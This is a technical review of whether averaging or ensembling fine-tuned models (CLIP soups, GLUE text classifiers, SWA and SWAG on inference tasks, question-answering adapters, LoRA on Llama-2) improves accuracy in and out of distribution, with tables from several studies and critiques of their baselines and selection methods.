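Two studies of CLIP models seem to contradict each other about which models to average. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models gains more when the angle between their updates (their task vectors) is larger. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concluded that merging works when the updates are well aligned, with a small angle between them.

Wortsman and colleagues compared each average with the mean accuracy of its two models, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared each merged model with the better of the two. The second baseline is higher by half the difference in accuracy between the models. If models with wider angles between their updates also tend to differ more in accuracy, the first baseline makes wide angles look better than the second does.

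Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report scores for pairs of four models that show how much this matters. The four are the best and worst of their 70 models on ImageNet (ID) and the best and worst under shift (OOD). The table gives the merged model's lead over each baseline, in percentage points.

| Pair | ID, over the mean | ID, over the better | OOD, over the mean | OOD, over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
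| Best ID, best OOD | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Best ID, worst OOD | 0.0 | −2.0 | +7.1 | +1.4 |
| Best ID, worst ID | +0.6 | −2.1 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| Best OOD, worst OOD | −0.6 | −1.4 | +4.7 | −2.3 |
| Best OOD, worst ID | +0.9 | −0.6 | +6.4 | +0.4 |
| Worst ID, worst OOD | +2.3 | +1.6 | +10.1 | +9.2 |

All six merged models beat the mean of their pair under shift, but only four beat the better model. On ImageNet, five of the six did worse than the better model. Whether a merge counts as a success can therefore depend on the baseline. These scores do not include the angles, so we cannot tell from them whether changing the baseline also reverses the relationship with angle.

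The merging rules also differ. Wortsman and colleagues took a plain average, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used Model Stock, which multiplies the average update in each layer by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. A layer keeps the whole average update if the two updates point the same way (c = 1) and returns to the base model if they are at right angles (c = 0). Model Stock therefore cannot benefit from updates at right angles, even if their plain average would be useful. In this experiment, the base model scored only 75.4% on ImageNet and 46.2% under shift.

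Angles this wide are not unusual. The distances that Neyshabur and colleagues report for models fine-tuned on clip art imply an angle of about 69 degrees between the updates from two runs, if both runs ended equally far from the base model. At that angle, Model Stock would keep only 53% of the average update.

Plain averaging also moves a model back toward the base, but less. If two updates have the same length and are at right angles, their average is 71% as long as either one. Being closer to the base helped under shift in the WiSE-FT experiments. It may therefore explain some of the gain that Wortsman and colleagues saw at wide angles, since their accuracy measure included the five shifted test sets.

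A few pairs collapsed when merged, which the baselines and merging rules do not fully explain. One pair scored 76.2% and 76.5% on ImageNet separately but 13.2% after merging. The two baselines differ by only 0.15 points for that pair, and a return to the base should have given about 75%. A loss barrier is a more likely cause, although Model Stock itself could also be responsible. When the cosine is negative, Model Stock's multiplier is negative too, so the merged layer moves away from the base in the opposite direction to the average update. Wortsman and colleagues limited their angle test to learning rates below 10⁻⁴, which excluded the runs most likely to have barriers between them.

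The evidence for alignment is also weaker than one might expect from 2,415 merged pairs. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues illustrated the role of alignment by plotting the layer-by-layer cosines of one successful pair and one unsuccessful pair, each picked at random. Their stronger evidence is a soup that starts from the best ImageNet model and adds only models whose updates are similar enough to those already included. This soup performed about as well as an ordinary greedy soup, even though it didn't use validation data to decide which models to add. Similarity is therefore useful for filtering out bad models, but this result doesn't show that the most similar models give the largest gains.

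The two findings are compatible if an intermediate angle works best. For updates of a given length, a wider angle puts the models further apart, which tends to lower the covariance of their errors but also raises the risk of a barrier. Two identical models would be perfectly aligned and gain nothing from averaging. A direct test would compare plain averages of the same pairs with both baselines, controlling for distance from the base model.

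When the models have learned different tasks, a small angle between their updates may instead mean that the tasks are competing for the same weights. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment that made the updates for different tasks more similar without changing each model's performance on its own task, and the merged model collapsed. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, that similar updates interfere less, but it tested 28 measures of how two models relate, including the cosine of the angle, and found that none predicted merging success well enough by itself. For a soup of models trained on one task, checking the averaged model on validation data is safer than relying on the angle.

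## Does averaging several fine-tuned text classifiers help?

The best-known test of soups on text is a small experiment in *Model soups* that Wortsman and colleagues call preliminary. It uses four tasks from GLUE, a 2018 collection of English language-understanding tests.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Validation examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean nearly the same? | 3,700 | 409 | Mean of accuracy and F1 |
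| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | 2,500 | 277 | Accuracy |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is a movie-review sentence positive? | 67,000 | 873 | Accuracy |

F1 combines the share of true paraphrases a model finds with the share of its "paraphrase" answers that are right. Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and is shown below multiplied by 100.

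The team fine-tuned BERT-base and T5-base, two Google models from 2018 and 2019, 32 times on each task. For each run, they randomly chose the random seed, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data (two, three or five). The appendix adds three more models. Each cell lists the scores of the best single model, the uniform soup and the greedy soup, in that order.

| Model | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
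|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.3 / 76.0 / 88.3 | 61.0 / 52.7 / 61.7 | 59.1 / 0.0 / 59.1 | 92.5 / 89.9 / 93.0 |
| BERT-large | 88.8 / 15.8 / 88.8 | 56.7 / 52.7 / 56.7 | 63.1 / 1.9 / 63.1 | 92.2 / 50.8 / 92.3 |
| T5-small | 89.7 / 82.7 / 89.7 | 70.0 / 61.7 / 70.0 | 42.2 / 10.4 / 43.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 91.7 |
| T5-base | 91.8 / 86.4 / 92.4 | 78.3 / 71.8 / 79.1 | 58.8 / 12.3 / 60.2 | 94.6 / 94.6 / 94.7 |
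| T5-large | 93.4 / 74.8 / 93.4 | 82.7 / 50.2 / 84.8 | 61.7 / 0.0 / 62.7 | 96.3 / 96.0 / 96.3 |

The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied with it in the other 10. The mean gain, ignoring the difference in metrics, was 0.4 points. For T5-base on CoLA, the paper reports a gain of 0.4, but the two scores it gives, 58.8 and 60.2, differ by 1.4. The appendix repeats both scores, so the mistake is probably in the reported gain.

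### Two sentence pairs

BERT-base gained 0.7 points on RTE because the soup got 171 of the 277 pairs right and the best single model got 169. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between the scores is less noisy because both models answered the same pairs, but even if they disagreed on only two pairs, the soup would get both right by chance one time in four. T5-base also gained two pairs on RTE, and its gain on SST-2 was a single sentence. The largest gain in the table, 2.1 points for T5-large on RTE, is six pairs.

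How the team chose the soups may have inflated these gains. For ImageNet, the appendix describes setting aside 2% of the training data to choose ingredients. It describes no such split for GLUE, where the reported scores come from the validation sets. If the greedy procedure used those same sets, the soup could not have lost to the best single model, because it starts from that model's score and never goes below it. The soup lost none of the twenty comparisons, which is consistent with this explanation. The best single model's score is also inflated, since it is the highest of 32, but choosing the soup on the same sets could inflate the soup's score further.

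The uniform soup avoids this problem because it involves no selection, but it never beat the best single model, and on CoLA three of the five uniform soups were close to guessing. The learning rates probably explain much of this. The team drew them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so about a third of the runs used a rate above 10⁻⁴. Averaging fine-tuned CLIP models already worked poorly at 10⁻⁴, the highest rate in the random search on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues also suspect the broad range of settings.

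None of these scores measures robustness, because GLUE's validation examples are all in-distribution.

### Checkpoint averaging on the same benchmark

Two studies tested SWA on GLUE and got different results. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva et al., 2022) reports no clear gain for RoBERTa-base on the validation sets. *Improving Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models via Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Lu, Kobyzev et al., 2022) reports a gain on every task's test set for DistilRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa-base with half as many layers. The table shows the seven tasks that both studies used. In QNLI, the model predicts whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, it predicts whether two questions are duplicates.

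| Task | RoBERTa-base, ordinary | Change with SWA | DistilRoBERTa, ordinary | Change with SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.41 | +0.09 | 53.3 | +0.4 |
| MRPC | 89.14 | +0.08 | 87.6 | +1.9 |
| RTE | 80.09 | −0.23 | 72.2 | +1.4 |
| SST-2 | 94.95 | −0.30 | 93.3 | +0.4 |
| QNLI | 92.96 | −0.08 | 90.4 | +1.0 |
| QQP | 91.36 | +0.01 | 88.9 | +0.4 |
| MultiNLI | 87.41 | +0.08 | 83.5 | +0.8 |

Kaddour and colleagues averaged one checkpoint per pass through the data from an ordinary training run, starting between 50% and 90% of the way through. Lu and colleagues trained for 30 passes, started averaging halfway, held the learning rate constant from then on and took checkpoints by training step rather than by pass. This should give more checkpoints, with larger differences between them. If the learning rate falls toward zero instead, as it usually does when fine-tuning RoBERTa, the last checkpoints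 are nearly identical, so averaging them cancels few errors.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues also tried their recipe on both versions of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. SWA raised F1 by 0.4 and 0.5 points for the smaller DistilRoBERTa but by only 0.2 points for RoBERTa-base.

However, Talman and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, took one checkpoint per pass and still found a gain. On MultiNLI genres that were also in the training data, SWA raised their accuracy from 86.53% to 87.60%, averaged over five seeds. Kaddour and colleagues' accuracy rose from 87.41% to 87.49%. The two averaged models scored almost the same, so most of the difference between the gains comes from the runs without SWA. SWA may help mainly when the training recipe is weaker, although neither paper tests this.

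Tuning also seems to affect the comparison between SWA and SAM, the training method that seeks flat regions. SAM scored best on 7 of the 10 language tasks that Kaddour and colleagues tried, but in Lu and colleagues' experiments it lowered the GLUE average from 81.3 to 80.9 because its CoLA score fell by almost six points.

### Soups of newer models

All of these models date from 2018 to 2019. The most direct recent test is by Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*. Their model, Laya, picks which of several described options fits a text, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. It has 421 million parameters, most of them in ModernBERT-large, a text encoder from 2024.

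The team at Intel fine-tuned Laya four times with different seeds and averaged the weights. On 743 English test items, the four models had a mean accuracy of 92.1%, and the best of them scored 92.6%. The averaged model scored 92.5%. Its estimated gain over the mean was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.3.

Averaging gave a clearer gain with a second training recipe, which added examples with altered option names so that the model would learn to rely on the descriptions. On the 743 items, soups of two seeds beat the mean of their members by 1.1 points (interval 0.6 to 1.7) and the best of the three seeds by 0.7. On the skill the recipe was meant to teach, the soups beat the mean of their members by 1.6 points but scored 0.9 points below the best seed. Averaging seeds of this model is therefore usually better than picking one at random, but not reliably better than picking the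 best one.

Khan and colleagues also tested the four-seed soup under distribution shift. On 156 tickets written in mixtures of languages, such as Hindi and English, the soup scored 95.5% and one ordinary fine-tuned model scored 96.2%, a difference of one ticket. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, the soup scored 37.8% and the ordinary model 36.5%. The model had scored 36.4% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had barely changed its accuracy there and left no loss for the soup to reverse. A language model wrote the training data, the 743 items and their labels, and a second language model disagreed with 1% to 6% of the labels in the six English sets, so differences of a few tenths of a point on those items mean little.

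The largest gain in recent work comes from a small mathematics model. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter base model three more times on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality text, varying the data order and the learning rate. They tested the plain average of the three resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, using two kinds of prompt, one of which ends with a marker that prompts the model to reason before it answers.

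| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8 | 59.2 |
| Run A | 67.4 | 73.0 |
| Run B | 66.2 | 74.6 |
| Run C | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| Uniform soup | 68.4 | 80.2 |

With the ordinary prompt, the soup leads the best run by one point, or five problems. With the reasoning prompt, it leads by 5.6 points, or 28 problems, which is almost three times the standard error of either score. The comparison is also fair to the single runs, since the best of them is chosen by its score on the test problems and the soup includes all three.

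Prignano and colleagues also tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, giving it worked examples in the style of MATH-500. Without the reasoning marker, the base model scored 80.5% and the soup 63.5%. They suspect that the soup is more sensitive to the mismatched format. This is the closest the paper comes to a shift test, but it compares the soup only with the base model, so the 17-point gap could come from the extra training rather than the averaging.

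*Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains from a larger experiment. The experiment covered mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and instruction tuning, for an Ant Group model that uses 1.3 billion of its 7.9 billion parameters for each token. Several runs started from one checkpoint and differed in data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimizer. The method averages the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss within each run, then averages the results across runs.

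| Method | Training compute | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint averaging within one run | One full run | 68.55 |
| Soup of final checkpoints | One full run, split between runs | 68.43 |
| Soup of final checkpoints | Three full runs | 68.67 |
| Trajectory Soup | One full run, split between runs | 68.72 |
| Trajectory Soup | Three full runs | 68.96 |

At equal compute, the full method scored 0.17 points higher than averaging within one run, while an ordinary soup of final checkpoints scored slightly lower than averaging within one run. The scores are for each method's best configuration and have no error margins, so the 0.17-point lead may be noise. With three times the compute, the lead was 0.41 points both before and after all the models went through the same instruction tuning. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, but Huang and colleagues do not separate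 them into familiar and shifted data.

*POINTS-Long* (2026) reports gains of similar size for a model that reads both images and text. Averaging two checkpoints trained with different learning rates added 0.3 to 0.7 points across its benchmarks. The paper also gives no separate result under distribution shift. Some newer soups, such as *Souper-Model* (2025), use benchmark results to choose and weight the models they average. If the final test uses the same benchmarks, these soups have the same selection problem as the GLUE experiment.

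### Why might text gain less than images?

A newly initialised classifier layer cannot explain the SWA results or the small gains in the GLUE soups, although separate runs could train such a layer in incompatible ways. All the checkpoints in an SWA run share the same starting layer. For the GLUE soups, Wortsman and colleagues added no new layer and turned each task into one that the base model could already attempt: BERT filled in a blank with the label, and T5 wrote the label as text.

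Small, noisy test sets can hide a real gain, but there is some evidence that noise is not hiding a large gain from SWA. On QQP and MultiNLI, the two largest GLUE tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured changes of 0.01 and 0.08 points, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.11, so a real gain of half a point would have been visible. The GLUE soup experiment included neither task, and the interval for Laya's four-seed soup is wide enough to include a gain as large as CLIP's on ImageNet.

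Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the training recipes were too similar. Their text runs varied only basic settings, while their image runs also varied data augmentation and label smoothing. They did not test this explanation on text. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also write that soups help most with many diverse checkpoints, but they rely on image studies.

The mid-training experiment offers better evidence for language models. Huang and colleagues compared the main directions in which pairs of runs moved through weight space. Interpolating between two runs helped more when their directions were less alike, with a correlation of −0.80 between similarity and gain. Laya's result is more ambiguous. An average of four models, each fine-tuned with a different kind of extra data, beat the mean score of its members by 1.3 points, compared with 0.3 for the four seeds. But the angles between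 updates were almost the same in both groups, so the extra gain did not come from wider angles and may have come from the different data.

Loss barriers, such as those Juneja and colleagues found between BERT classifiers, are another possible cause. If no other model can be averaged with the first without hurting performance, a greedy soup remains a single model, which would produce ties like those in half of the GLUE table.

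Newer models show less evidence of barriers when they share a base. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that soups of language models trained separately from scratch performed close to chance, while soups made in continued pre-training slightly beat output ensembles. Khan and colleagues report a barrier of 0.7 points of accuracy between two seeds of Laya, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5, but this amounts to only about five test items. It was also measured at the lowest-scoring of nine points on the line between the two models, and picking the lowest of several noisy scores tends to produce a dip even if the true accuracy is constant.

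Pre-training the base model on less varied data could also reduce the gain, as it did when Wortsman and colleagues replaced CLIP with a model pre-trained on ImageNet-22k. T5 was pre-trained on a much larger and more varied collection of web text than BERT, and its greedy soups gained in 7 of 12 cases, against 3 of 8 for BERT. But the two families also differ in architecture and training objective, and T5-small, pre-trained on the same text as the larger T5 models, gained on only one task. A proper test would vary only the pre-training text.

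The best-supported explanation for the smaller gains on text is that GLUE contains no distribution shift. CLIP's greedy soup gained far more on shifted images than on ImageNet itself, where it gained 0.65 points. The ImageNet gain is the right one to compare with the mean gain of 0.4 on GLUE, and this comparison removes most of the apparent gap between images and text, although selection on the validation data may have inflated the GLUE figure. The SWA experiments by Talman and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Averaging gained about one point on data similar to the training set and about two when a model trained on photo captions was tested on MultiNLI, but it gained nothing on a third inference dataset.

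## Do averaging and ensembling help inference and question-answering models on new domains?

SNLI and MultiNLI are suitable for testing domain shift because their annotators worked from very similar instructions. They differ mainly in their source text, which is captions in SNLI and ten genres in MultiNLI. MultiNLI's matched test set covers the five genres in its training data, and its mismatched test set covers the other five.

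Talman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each corpus and tested it on both, and on SICK, a 2014 collection of 9,840 sentence pairs. SICK's developers started from captions of photographs and videos and used rules to build pairs that depend on negation, conjunction, relative clauses and other logical features. For example, a pair might be "a dog is running" and "no dog is running".

The table shows mean accuracy over the five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. SWAG extends SWA by sampling extra models around the average.

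| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Ordinary training | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.80 (0.26) | 91.47 (0.24) | 91.59 (0.14) |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI matched | 86.53 (0.20) | 87.60 (0.19) | 87.76 (0.12) |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI mismatched | 86.31 (0.26) | 87.34 (0.29) | 87.51 (0.19) |
| SNLI | MultiNLI matched | 77.31 (0.57) | 79.67 (0.37) | 79.33 (0.21) |
| SNLI | MultiNLI mismatched | 77.40 (0.78) | 79.44 (0.19) | 79.24 (0.29) |
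| MultiNLI | SNLI | 82.84 (0.74) | 84.15 (0.35) | 84.45 (0.27) |
| SNLI | SICK | 57.08 (0.77) | 57.09 (0.32) | 57.17 (0.37) |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.63 (0.94) | 56.17 (0.60) | 56.53 (0.91) |

SWA improved models trained on SNLI's image captions by 2.36 and 2.04 points on MultiNLI, and models trained on MultiNLI by 1.31 points on SNLI. The standard errors of these differences are between 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to lucky seeds. On in-distribution data, the gains were 0.67 points for SNLI and 1.07 for MultiNLI.

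The gains under shift are larger partly because there were more errors to remove. SWA removed 9% to 10% of the errors when models were trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, 8% in the reverse direction, and 7% to 8% on in-distribution data, so the proportion of errors it removed was only slightly higher under shift. On the matched MultiNLI set, a model trained on SNLI scored 9.2 points lower than one trained on MultiNLI, and SWA closed about a quarter of that gap.

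A change of genre does not always reduce accuracy. Models trained on five MultiNLI genres were only 0.22 points less accurate on the other five, and SWA improved accuracy equally on both sets.

Talman and colleagues' baseline may be weak, however. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) lists results from earlier studies that trained models on SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI. In two of these studies, ordinary RoBERTa models scored between 79.3% and 80.1%, about the same as Talman and colleagues' SWA models. The list does not state the size of these RoBERTa models, and a larger one would score higher. Still, some of SWA's gain under distribution shift may come from making up for a weaker training recipe, as the comparison with Kaddour and colleagues suggested for in-distribution data.

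### What SWAG adds

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, also estimates how much the weights varied during training:

1. Average the checkpoints to get θ_SWA, as in SWA.
2. Compute each weight's variance across the checkpoints. A weight with the values 1, 2 and 3 has a mean of 2 and a variance of (1 + 4 + 9)/3 − 2² = 2/3. These variances form a diagonal matrix, Σ_diag.
3. For each of the last K checkpoints, record the difference from the running average as a column of a matrix D. The matrix Σ_low = DDᵀ/(K − 1) captures which weights tend to change together.
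4. Draw N models from a normal distribution with mean θ_SWA and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low). Run them all on the input and average their predicted probabilities.

SWAG is an output ensemble built from a single training run. Talman and colleagues drew 20 models, so each answer took 20 inference passes instead of one. SWAG was not clearly more accurate than SWA. It was slightly better on in-distribution data and when trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, and slightly worse when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, but none of these differences reached two standard errors.

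SWA and SWAG made the predicted probabilities more realistic. SNLI and MultiNLI include labels from five annotators for each test pair, and the annotators often disagree. Talman and colleagues measured the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the annotators' labels, where lower is better. For models trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI's matched set, it was 1.13 with ordinary training, 0.90 with SWA and 0.80 with SWAG. An ordinary model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.87 on the same set, so SWAG matched the annotators' uncertainty better than that model, even though its accuracy was seven points lower. Simply lowering an ordinary model's confidence might also have helped, but they did not test this.

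### Wider optima or less noise?

Talman and colleagues attribute the gains under shift to SWA finding flatter minima, but they did not measure flatness. A simpler explanation is that the weights still fluctuate randomly late in training, and averaging removes some of this noise.

The spread between seeds fits the noise explanation. SWA cut the average standard deviation over the five cross-dataset tests from 0.76 to 0.37 points, but on in-distribution data the standard deviation stayed at 0.24. We would expect this pattern if unfamiliar inputs amplify small random differences between runs. But a flat region of the loss surface could also make models more consistent, and standard deviations from five runs are imprecise.

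Evidence from other training tasks also suggests that averaging helps by removing noise. Ajroldi and colleagues note that averaging helps considerably early in training but less toward the end. As the learning rate falls, there is less noise to remove. This would also explain why SWA helps more when the ordinary recipe is weaker.

Talman and colleagues did not compare SWA with an output ensemble of the same checkpoints, which would be a good way to separate the two explanations. The ensemble would cancel much of the same noise without needing any single set of weights to lie in a flat region. If it gained as much as SWA, the result could be explained without wider optima.

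### Why SICK shows no gain

On SICK, SWA reduced the spread between models trained on SNLI from 0.77 to 0.32 points, but raised mean accuracy by only 0.01. For models trained on MultiNLI, accuracy fell by 0.46 points, less than one standard error. Under the error decomposition by Ramé and colleagues, most of the errors on SICK seem to come from bias, which averaging cannot reduce.

Models trained on SNLI scored 20 points lower on SICK than on MultiNLI, even though SICK and SNLI both draw on captions of Flickr photographs. Unfamiliar text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low SICK scores. Talman and colleagues conclude that the training data is a poor fit for SICK, which suggests that its labels follow different rules.

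Inference datasets may differ in whether both sentences must describe the same scene. If they must, "a dog is running" contradicts "a dog is asleep"; otherwise the sentences could describe two different dogs, and the right answer is neutral. Checkpoints fine-tuned on one dataset would all learn its convention, so averaging them would preserve the resulting errors on a dataset with a different convention.

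### Training one model to imitate an ensemble

Stacey and Rei tested ensembles on the same shift from SNLI to MultiNLI, using distillation. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities of one or more teacher models. With several teachers, the student learns their mean prediction. The ensemble then adds computation during training but not during inference, since only the student runs on new inputs.

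The students were BERT and DeBERTa, a stronger text model, and their teachers had the same architectures. Each student learned from either one teacher or seven.

| Student | Test set | No distillation | One teacher | Seven teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI (ID) | 90.59 | 90.72 | 90.94 |
| BERT | MultiNLI matched (OOD) | 74.97 | 75.50 | 75.98 |
| BERT | MultiNLI mismatched (OOD) | 75.01 | 75.42 | 75.90 |
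| DeBERTa | SNLI (ID) | 92.53 | 92.70 | 92.89 |
| DeBERTa | MultiNLI matched (OOD) | 84.56 | 84.83 | 85.29 |
| DeBERTa | MultiNLI mismatched (OOD) | 84.78 | 85.24 | 85.52 |

Using seven teachers instead of one added 0.3 to 0.5 points on MultiNLI and about 0.2 on SNLI. These gains are modest, but improvements on this shift are hard to achieve, and five of eight earlier methods that Stacey and Rei list lowered accuracy on MultiNLI. The BERT teachers came from separate pre-training runs, so plain weight averaging would probably have failed on them.

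### Question answering on twelve unseen datasets

In extractive question answering, a model receives a question and a passage and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. Given "Where was Marie Curie educated?", it might mark the name of a university. F1 here measures the word overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one.

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to build question-answering systems that generalise to new datasets. Ten teams trained systems on six datasets with passages from Wikipedia, news and web pages. The organisers tested the systems on twelve other datasets, whose sources included biomedical articles, film plots, school exams and lecture transcripts. Teams had development data for six of the twelve and did not know what the other six were.

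Most question-answering models score each word in the passage as a possible start of the answer and as a possible end. An output ensemble adds up these scores across models and picks the span with the highest total. Two of the teams that described their systems submitted ensembles.

The winning system, from Baidu, combined two models and reached a mean F1 of 72.5 on the twelve datasets, against 61.8 for the organisers' BERT-large baseline. Ensembling accounts for only a small part of this lead. *D-NET* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that on the development data for the six known test datasets, the baseline scored 58.67, a single BERT model in Baidu's setup scored 66.35, and the submitted ensemble scored 69.67. The single model started from a version of BERT with extra training on synthetic questions, so better initial training produced most of the improvement.

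The other submitted ensemble, from *CLER* (Takahashi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2019), combined three BERT-based models that differed only in their random seed. The table compares both teams' ensembles on development data.

| System | Models run | Familiar datasets (ID) | Six new datasets (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLER, one model | 1 | 79.2 | 62.0 |
| CLER, three seeds | 3 | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| D-NET, one BERT | 1 | 83.19 | 67.45 |
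| D-NET, four BERTs | 4 | 84.25 | 68.33 |
| D-NET, four XLNets | 4 | 84.45 | 69.56 |
| D-NET, XLNet and ERNIE | 2 | 84.15 | 69.67 |
| D-NET, XLNet, ERNIE and distilled BERT | 3 | 84.82 | 70.42 |

Combining models with the same base raised scores by about one point on familiar datasets and by 0.7 to 0.9 points on new ones. The share of errors it removed was less than half as large on the new datasets. The CLER comparison on OOD data favors the single model, because Takahashi and colleagues chose that model by its score on the same six datasets. The ensemble still beat it on five of them. The single D-NET BERT is one member of the four-model ensemble, and Li and colleagues do not report every member's score, so another member may have scored higher.

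Ensembles worked better when they combined different base models. One XLNet and one ERNIE 2.0, two other pre-trained models from 2019, together matched four XLNets on the new datasets. Models with different pre-training probably make less similar errors, so more of their errors cancel. Adding a BERT model raised the score further, but Baidu had distilled it from the four-BERT ensemble, so it carried information from several models. The weights in these mixed ensembles could not be averaged because the networks did not share a base model.

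Fine-tuning on a small amount of labelled data from the new domain helped more than ensembling. Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned their baseline separately on the development data for each of the six known test datasets, using 674 to 2,948 questions per dataset. Mean F1 rose by 4.6 points.

### Averaging question-answering adapters

*Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering* (Friedman, Dodge and Chen, 2021) tested merging on the same datasets. Its system, MADE, adds one adapter to RoBERTa-base for each training dataset. Each adapter has about 1.8 million weights, roughly 1% of the size of the base model.

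1. Train the whole network on all six datasets. Each example updates the shared RoBERTa weights and only its own dataset's adapter and answer-scoring layer.
2. Freeze the shared weights and continue training each adapter and scoring layer on its own dataset.
3. For an unseen dataset, average the six adapters and the six scoring layers to make one model.

Friedman and colleagues tested the result on the six new datasets that have development data, without further training. They compared it with one RoBERTa-base model trained jointly on all six training datasets, and with an average of six adapters trained separately on a frozen RoBERTa-base.

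| Model | Mean F1 on six new datasets |
|---|---|
| One jointly trained model | 62.1 |
| MADE average, without step 2 | 62.9 |
| MADE average, all steps | 63.5 |
| Average of separately trained adapters | 42.7 |

MADE beat joint training on all six datasets, but nearly three-quarters of the total gain came from film plots (3.9 points) and biomedical articles (2.5 points). An output ensemble of the six adapters performed similarly to their average but needed six inference passes. The comparison with joint training does not isolate the effect of averaging, since MADE also differs in architecture and training procedure.

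The average of the separately trained adapters did poorly even though the adapters worked well on their own datasets, with a mean ID score of 80.8, only 1.4 points below MADE's. Friedman and colleagues suggest that these adapters were too different from one another to average well, despite sharing a frozen base model. Joint training may have kept the MADE adapters compatible, much as shared early training did in the experiments by Frankle and colleagues. But averaging is not the only possible cause of the 21-point gap, because each separately trained adapter also generalised worse than its MADE counterpart before averaging.

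MADE's advantage shrank when labelled examples from the new dataset were available. With 16 examples, averaging the adapters and then fine-tuning scored 1.3 points higher than fine-tuning the jointly trained model. With 256, it scored 0.3 points lower, but fine-tuning the adapters before averaging them scored 0.4 points higher.

### Fine-tuned large language models

Tests of large language models that change only the domain are hard to find, particularly for weight averaging. A common setup is to fine-tune LoRA adapters on OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice questions on elementary science, and test them on ARC, which has school science questions, and on subjects from MMLU, a broader multiple-choice benchmark. The format stays the same, but the required knowledge changes and the questions can be much harder.

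Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, used this setup with Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023.

| Method | OpenBookQA (ID) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU law | MMLU computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 77.9 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| Output ensemble of five ordinary runs | 78.0 | 60.6 | 50.4 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
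| SWA, one run | 81.2 | 66.5 | 56.0 | 40.4 | 46.2 |
| Output ensemble of five SWA runs | 83.3 | 68.4 | 58.1 | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.9 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 37.3 | 45.1 |

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) gained 3.4 to 6.3 points under distribution shift, while an ensemble of ordinary runs gained almost nothing. Ensembling the SWA models added about two more points. Taken alone, these results would be strong evidence that checkpoint averaging helps and that it does more than remove random differences between runs.

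The last row is a reason for caution. Onal and colleagues took its scores from an earlier study of the Laplace approximation, which *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to estimate uncertainty after fine-tuning. The Laplace method's ID score is close to that of the ordinary run, but its ARC-Easy score is 18 points higher. An uncertainty estimate is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the earlier study's fine-tuned model was probably much better under shift to begin with. SWA closed only about a third of the ARC-Easy gap, but it scored higher than the Laplace method on the two MMLU subjects.

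SWA also made the model overconfident. On ARC-Easy, its negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, rose from 0.96 to 1.43, whereas removing noise would normally lower it. The training itself may explain some of SWA's accuracy gain, because the SWA runs used a different learning-rate schedule, and longer training often raises accuracy and overconfidence together. SWAG brought the negative log-likelihood back down to 1.02, and an ensemble of five SWAG models reached 0.86, but neither was more accurate under distribution shift than the corresponding SWA method.

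More recent comparisons of output ensembles show little benefit under shift. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), an ensemble with three times as many adapter weights as a single model raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 82.53% to 83.53%. On the shifted sets, which were the two ARC sets and MMLU chemistry and physics, mean accuracy was 53.4% for the single model and 53.2% for the ensemble. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), an output ensemble of checkpoints scored 0.5 points higher than an ordinary model on OpenBookQA, but its mean over six shifted sets was 51.8%, against 52.4% for the ordinary model. *C-LoRA* (2025) reports that ensembles are generally more accurate under shift than its own method, but this does not show that they beat a single ordinary run.

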